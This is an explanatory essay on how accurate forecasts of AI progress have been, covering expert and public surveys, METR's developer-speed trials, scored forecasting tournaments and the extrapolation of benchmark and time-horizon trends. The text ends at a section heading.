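AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 85% of the recipients did not reply. Of those who did, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents held that view, to about 91%, if all of them did. The true share is surely nearer the middle, but the survey alone can't show how close it is to 38%.

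Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who answered their survey. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract people with strong opinions about AI risk, and they offered each respondent $50 after a trial run showed that payment raised the response rate. They looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found none large enough to change the results much. The mix of respondents still matters, because those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

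Expertise in AI does not give researchers special knowledge of other jobs that AI might take over, such as surgery or electrical work. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers to name one of the last occupations to be automated. They most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), compared with 56 answers for healthcare practitioners. They may understand the difficulty of their own work better than that of other people's, or they may have reasoned that machines able to do AI research would soon learn to do everything else.

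LEAP found little difference between kinds of expert. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between its groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 expected by chance. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to detect a difference between them and everyone else unless it was large.

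*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared a much larger sample of such employees, all from Anthropic, with American adults in August 2026. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

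The two groups answered under different conditions. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, which the company did not weight. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and the researchers weighted them to match the U.S. population. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option but could skip questions. When the polling firm asked another 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, so the public's view may be changing quickly or may be unsettled.

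Sacher and colleagues think different experience of AI explains the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They also agreed about the job market, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. Anthropic's employees use the most advanced systems every day, so they may know something most people don't.

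The staff also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there. The survey can't separate the effects of knowledge, self-selection and financial interest, because all three apply to the same people. Someone who thinks direct experience explains most of the difference has reason to lean toward the staff's forecast. A survey of heavy AI users with no stake in an AI company would test that explanation better.

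When the researchers fed the survey answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, the median adult's answers implied U.S. growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Those figures depend on how well people can judge how much faster AI makes them.

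### Developers who thought they were faster

In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with the measured effect. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

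For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, afterwards thought they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted time savings of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers knew the work, yet even after doing it they believed AI had saved them time. Perhaps using AI takes less effort, and people mistake less effort for less time.

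The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI tools ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralize the result and conclude that AI tools were not useful, when its own research had recently shown AI completing tasks that take people one to two hours. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so an AI assistant had less to add.

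In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. As METR (2026) reported in February, it collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The 10 who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect at all, and METR considers the results unreliable for several reasons:

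- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if chance had assigned it to be done without AI. One developer finished none of these.
- People who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

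If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial underestimates the time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 15%, but if developers withhold 15 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of about 9%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably lower bounds and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

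The follow-up makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to today's tools, but it doesn't make self-reports more trustworthy, because nobody has shown that the developers who claim the largest gains are right. METR's experience also suggests that self-reports will become harder to check as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Until someone finds a way to check them, forecasters should treat reported time savings, including those of Anthropic's staff, as evidence of enthusiasm and use more than of productivity.

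### What public surveys measure well

Surveys are much better at measuring what people do, feel and want than at predicting what will happen, because people know whether they used a chatbot last week and whether AI worries them. The public's forecasts usually differ from those of experts. In LEAP's first three surveys, members of the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. They expected AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, compared with the experts' 18%. Only outcomes can show which group is closer to the truth, regardless of how many people share its view.

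Use is the easiest thing for a survey to measure. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of U.S. adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, based on a May 2026 poll by Elon University. However, the report describes the sample as U.S. adults in its text and as adults who use language models in its source line. If the sample left out non-users, the true figure for all adults would be lower.

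The best evidence on public worry about AI comes from a question that the same pollster repeats in the same words. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It randomizes the order of the first two options so that the order doesn't favor either one. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were mainly excited. The latest poll surveyed 3,488 people and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the two-point rise since 2025 could be chance, but the rise since 2021 is too large to be chance.

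Question wording also matters. The Elon poll made people choose between saying that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks and saying that it will help us find greater purpose. The first statement was chosen by 64% and the second by 36%, so nobody was recorded as undecided. Pew's question lets people say they feel both ways, and 37% did.

Polls can also show what voters want from governments, which affects how fast companies can build and deploy AI. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans, large enough to report results for individual states. The poll found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI, and according to press reports, 71% wanted the government involved. The 71% figure is better evidence of pressure on politicians than of support for any particular rule, because it reveals little about which law people would support or what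 they would give up for it. The state results also vary in reliability, since New York had 1,902 respondents and Alaska only 232.

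## How accurate have forecasters of AI progress been when scored?

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. Many of the forecast dates have now passed.

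### The 2016 survey and its repeat

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the survey's forecasts with events up to 2023 and judged the survey "just right" overall. The dates by which the median expert gave a 50% chance were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one forecast missed badly, because the experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a simple video game, and no AI had.

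Another analyst scored the same forecasts in February 2023 and largely agreed. The analyst counted 10 of the 32 milestones as having happened, while the experts' answers implied about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so as a group they had no obvious bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

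But a score of 0.21 shows little skill, because giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts' dates contained some information about which tasks would come first, since randomly shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. The experts were much better at predicting how many milestones would happen than which ones.

The score also depends on how a judge interprets each milestone, and readers disputed several rulings. The AI system AlphaStar had outperformed 99.8% of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II but had not beaten the champions, and the milestone required wins against the best players. Speech recognition software transcribed better than a typical person but perhaps not better than a professional. The analyst changed two rulings after such objections, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

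The history essay mattered even more. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, the year the experts had named, but the other analyst did not count it. The experts had given it a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven. After five and a half years, the analyst's method rounded this down to a 10% forecast. Counting the essay as a success raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, this ruling raises the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

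Both judges counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, but the question was about what laboratories could achieve if they tried. Hardly any laboratory was trying to win at Angry Birds, for example. The true number of feasible milestones was therefore probably above 10, and the experts were probably a little more pessimistic than the scoring suggests. The scoring also covers only the respondents who named years. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates tended to expect later progress, and their ten-year forecasts did not come due until 2026.

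AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones happened, all earlier than the median expert forecast. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to beat poker champions in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019.

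Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, and that five to ten years sounds reasonable for a moderately hard task whenever they are asked. If respondents had a calendar date in mind, their forecast dates would not have changed between 2016 and 2022. If they were only picking a reasonable-sounding number of years, the dates would have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later. On this account, the 2016 panel did well partly because AI happened to reach the milestones in about the time that sounded reasonable.

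The 2016 errors did have a pattern, however. Researchers expected too much progress in game-playing and robotics, and too little in language and programming, which AI companies have since built their businesses on. The balance of errors came partly from the mix of tasks on the list. The same experts would have looked pessimistic if the list had included fewer video games and more writing.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

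Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid many of these disputes because checking them requires less judgment. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on two difficult tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school, university and professional subjects. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and its creators had warned that larger models alone would not make much progress on it.

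Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, recounts the results:

| Test | Score when the test came out | Contest forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, so they were too confident as well as wrong about the most likely score. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score, and he thought most of his colleagues expected a lower one than he did.

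In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts of benchmark scores for July 2023. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two good results are a short record, but he had evidently learned from the first round, unlike most of the respondents to AI Impacts' survey that same summer.

In a larger test that began in 2019, Metaculus volunteers competed for prize money on 111 questions about AI, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the tournament, checked the forecasts for bias by testing whether the true values fell evenly across the predicted ranges.

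The 69 questions passed this test for bias when taken together, but the analyst found two opposite errors after separating them by subject. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference.

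The analyst was rightly wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the chips used for AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

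The forecasts were only slightly informative. Metaculus scores numerical forecasts by how much probability they put near the true value, with zero for spreading probability evenly over the possible range. The average score was 0.70 on these AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's numerical questions. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. Forecasts on questions with distant deadlines did not score noticeably worse than those with near deadlines, so the low scores seem to be due more to the subject than to the time horizon.

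Metaculus's forecasts of general AI also moved a good deal. The forecast for its easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then drifted later. It fell sharply again in April 2022, after Google's paper on its PaLM model showed that more computing power kept making models better. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely moved it. Alexander observed that if the 2023 estimate was right, the estimate from three years earlier was off by about 25 years.

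### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts answered the same forecasting questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that were later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading math contest for high-school students.

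| Result that came true | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four, though neither group did well. The errors are not independent, because better language models raised all of the scores at once. But the chance of all four results can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most about a 2% chance of all four, and the experts' at most about 9%.

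The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution does not explain their errors on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected more technological progress in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions. Their advantage on AI is therefore not a sign of better judgment in general.

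The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat the "no change" and "same trend" rules. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The comparison pools every subject, so it doesn't show how the rules would have done on the AI questions alone, though "no change" would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

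The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. These medians seem to have beaten the "no change" baseline, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the "same trend" baseline. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, but on AI most participants erred in the same direction, so taking the median could not remove their shared error.

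In the tournament, participants' accuracy so far on short-range questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views on catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate quarter. These results do not help settle the dispute over AI risk, though they rest on only 38 questions, few of which concerned AI.

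Discussion did not always help either. Participants forecast that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. According to a reader who checked the tournament's report, the experts began with much higher figures and lowered them after talking with the superforecasters. Cotra wrote in 2023 that she expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. The training-cost question does not resolve until 2030. Another question due that year is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%.

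### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were very different from the tournament's participants. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

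The research group Epoch AI helped write up the results. Its table covers five benchmarks relevant to AI's ability to do AI research, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last column divides the gain the median respondent forecast by the actual gain, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate. Where OpenAI's o3 model set a new record while the survey was open, the starting score reflects that record.

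| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
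| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and those for the other benchmarks were within about 20 points. They were much more accurate than the tournament's forecasts, but the respondents were predicting only a year ahead and had just seen o3 score twelve times the previous FrontierMath record. The score used to judge the RE-Bench forecast was also rough, because it came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and some stronger models were never tested.

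Respondents' written explanations help account for the two worst benchmark forecasts. On Cybench, some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch's analyst found those arguments sound and was puzzled that the scores stopped near 81%.

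Respondents who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be chance. As in the tournament, the scored questions gave no reason to prefer either side's long-run view.

Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's organizers had given them an outdated starting figure, in which OpenAI's revenue dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' annualized revenue was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, more than a third below the result. Stock analysts, a more cautious group, had underestimated Nvidia's sales in much the same way, so the respondents' enthusiasm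 for AI did not prevent this kind of error.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however, perhaps because they think about it more than most people do. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%.

The organizers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, almost entirely because of the weapons question. Respondents had doubted that a model could help a novice much. OpenAI dropped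 a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

### The expert panel's forecasts so far

Most of the questions put to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, are still open. The designers pay panelists partly for accuracy, using scoring rules under which an honest answer earns the most on average, so panelists have no financial reason to shade their estimates toward what sounds respectable. For example, when panelists estimate a 75th percentile, the rule described by Murphy and colleagues penalizes a forecast that is too low more heavily than one that is too high by the same amount.

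The early evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours, close to the median expert's year-end forecast of 3.4. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had forecast 3.5 hours and the public 3, so METR's estimate exceeded the public's median year-end forecast before the survey closed.

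The panel also forecast when such a horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early November 2026 or the end of January 2027 at METR's two doubling rates for 50% horizons. The 80% horizon may grow at a different pace, and long horizons are hard to measure, but a forecast of 2030 implies a sharp slowdown.

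The pattern is similar in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. According to the panel's background notes, the best score in April 2025 was 19%. By the end of that year it was 40.7%, so almost two-fifths of the rise experts expected over more than five years had happened in under nine months. Progress could still slow, since the remaining problems are the hardest.

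Between August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median estimates as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

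On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages and was unreadable.

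The proof came about 14 months after the panel answered. If LEAP counts it, the median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 will have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The experts were right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but it happened much sooner than they expected. A single event can't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, because one in ten such events should happen. But the panel's forecasts of time horizons and FrontierMath were also too low.

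LEAP may not count Anthropic's Riemann proof yet. The question resolves on credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the latter case, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

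The forecasting question requires only a credible report of a solution, but some panelists seem to have confused this with the conditions for the prize. Many who gave low chances pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before paying, and concluded that a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 was nearly impossible however good AI became. Some of the low forecasts may therefore reflect a misreading of the rules rather than doubts about AI.

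The panelists' reasons also only partly matched what happened. Optimists often cited Google DeepMind's hope of soon solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, but the 2026 proof concerned a different problem and came from a different company. Pessimists cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Some pessimists thought current models could only recombine known techniques, so AI would first need a new design.

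LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it arrives this century, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Trusting these dates means believing that the panel, which underestimated progress over one year, is not doing the same over 24 years.

Panelists have begun to raise their forecasts modestly. The institute asked the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on the scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

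### Cotra scores herself

Cotra's forecasts are unusual because they include both tasks she expected AI to manage in 2026 and tasks she thought it probably would not. In January she picked five areas and, for each, named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She reviewed all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

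| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
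| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Arguable |

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video about on schedule. It was debatable whether AI had completed the hardest mathematics task. It had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that it could write up the results well enough for a journal.

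Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be completed by the end of the year. If they were completed at an even pace, about three would have been done by mid-August, when 60% of the forecast period had passed. Three or four had been, so the count is only weak evidence for her impression of faster progress. That impression rests mostly on how decisively AI managed the mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad, and on her earlier underestimate of time horizons.

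Cotra relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to gather and judge the evidence. Fable initially counted the short film as done and rated it likely that an AI had organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Cotra overruled both judgments. She also noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which are easier for AI than most real work. When she made her forecasts, people whose views she respected had told her the forecasts were probably too bullish.

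### Who erred, and in which direction

| Forecasters | Progress was faster than forecast | About right | Progress was slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Language and programming | Number of milestones reached | Games and robotics |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Nearly every milestone that had happened by 2023 | | |
| Metaculus, 2019–2023 | Benchmarks | Economic measures | Computing power and paper counts |
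| Tournament participants, 2022 | AI benchmarks and the Olympiad | | Climate technology |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Revenue, Cybench, OSWorld and weapons risk | RE-Bench and FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified and public concern |
| LEAP experts, 2025–2026 | Time horizons, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis (all provisional) | | |
| Cotra, 2026 | Time horizons, mathematics and games | Logistics and video | |

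Forecasters have most often underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tests. Developers can train models directly on such tasks. Forecasts have been about right or too high where success depends on machines in the physical world, cooperation among many people, or public attention. Revenue is the main exception, because it depends on millions of customers and still grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

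The results in the table are not all independent. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and the same improvement in language models surprised both sets of forecasters. After 2022, forecasters who had been surprised and then looked closely at the trends, such as Steinhardt and the AI Digest's respondents, did much better at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead.

Open-ended questions about dates, such as "When will AI prove the Riemann hypothesis?", also bias the early record toward forecasts that were too late. These questions resolve early if progress is fast and stay open for years if it is slow, so many forecasts that will turn out too early haven't been scored yet. Benchmark questions with fixed deadlines don't have this problem, and forecasts were too low on most of those as well, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

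Superforecasters have changed more than any other group. In 2022 they gave AI's eventual successes less than half the probability that domain experts did. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP expected eight-hour time horizons two years sooner than the experts did, and AGI three years sooner. In most of the earlier disagreements on LEAP, the experts had expected more progress.

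## How accurate is extrapolating benchmark trends, and what do the scores miss?

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests that a computer can mark. Trend extrapolation instead fits a curve to past scores and extends it into the future, though choosing the curve, the tasks and the starting date still takes judgment.

### Scores with a ceiling

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right, which can't exceed 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-curve to the scores. An S-curve rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. The standard one, the logistic curve, assumes that the odds of success (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow by the same factor every year.

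On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the best score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025. That raised the odds of success from about 2.5 to about 4.2, a factor of 1.7. If the odds grew by the same factor in 2026, the score would reach about 88% by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 93.9% by April.

An S-curve is least useful for forecasting when scores are near zero. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. A curve fitted to the March scores could have reached 79% in almost any year.

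The forecaster also has to assume where the ceiling is, and faulty questions can put it below 100%. METR avoids S-curves for its time horizons because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish it as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate tampering takes about four hours, according to The Decoder. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

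METR then has the AI model try each of the 228 tasks six to eight times and records whether each attempt passes. From the results, it estimates two numbers for the model, h and β, which link the odds of success to the human time t:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

If a task takes people exactly h, the odds of success are 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

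For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.66 | 40% |
| 48 hours | 0.44 | 30% |

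The curve is so shallow that doubling the task from 12 hours to 24 lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points, so a small difference in success rate changes the horizon a lot. With the same β but a 55% success rate on 12-hour tasks, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 17 hours.

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of similar length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

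Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

### A backtest from February 2025

Backtesting a method means working out what it would have predicted from the data available at some past date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizon at the time, about 50 minutes. METR's first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might recently have sped up to a doubling about every four months. Over one year, seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and four-month doubling multiplies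 it by 2³, or 8.

| Model | Months after February 2025 | Forecast, seven-month doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | METR's first published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 3.3 hours | 9.4 hours | 16 hours or more |

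The four-month line did well for nine months and then was too low. The seven-month line was too low throughout, even though it was based on six years of data. Both beat the "no change" rule, which would have given 50 minutes in every row.

METR has since revised some of the figures being forecast. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to about 3.6 hours, and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose only slightly, to 60 minutes. Extending the four-month line from 60 minutes gives about 2.8 hours for GPT-5, below the revised 3.6, so the line's near-perfect forecast in the table was partly luck.

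### Why the interval is so wide

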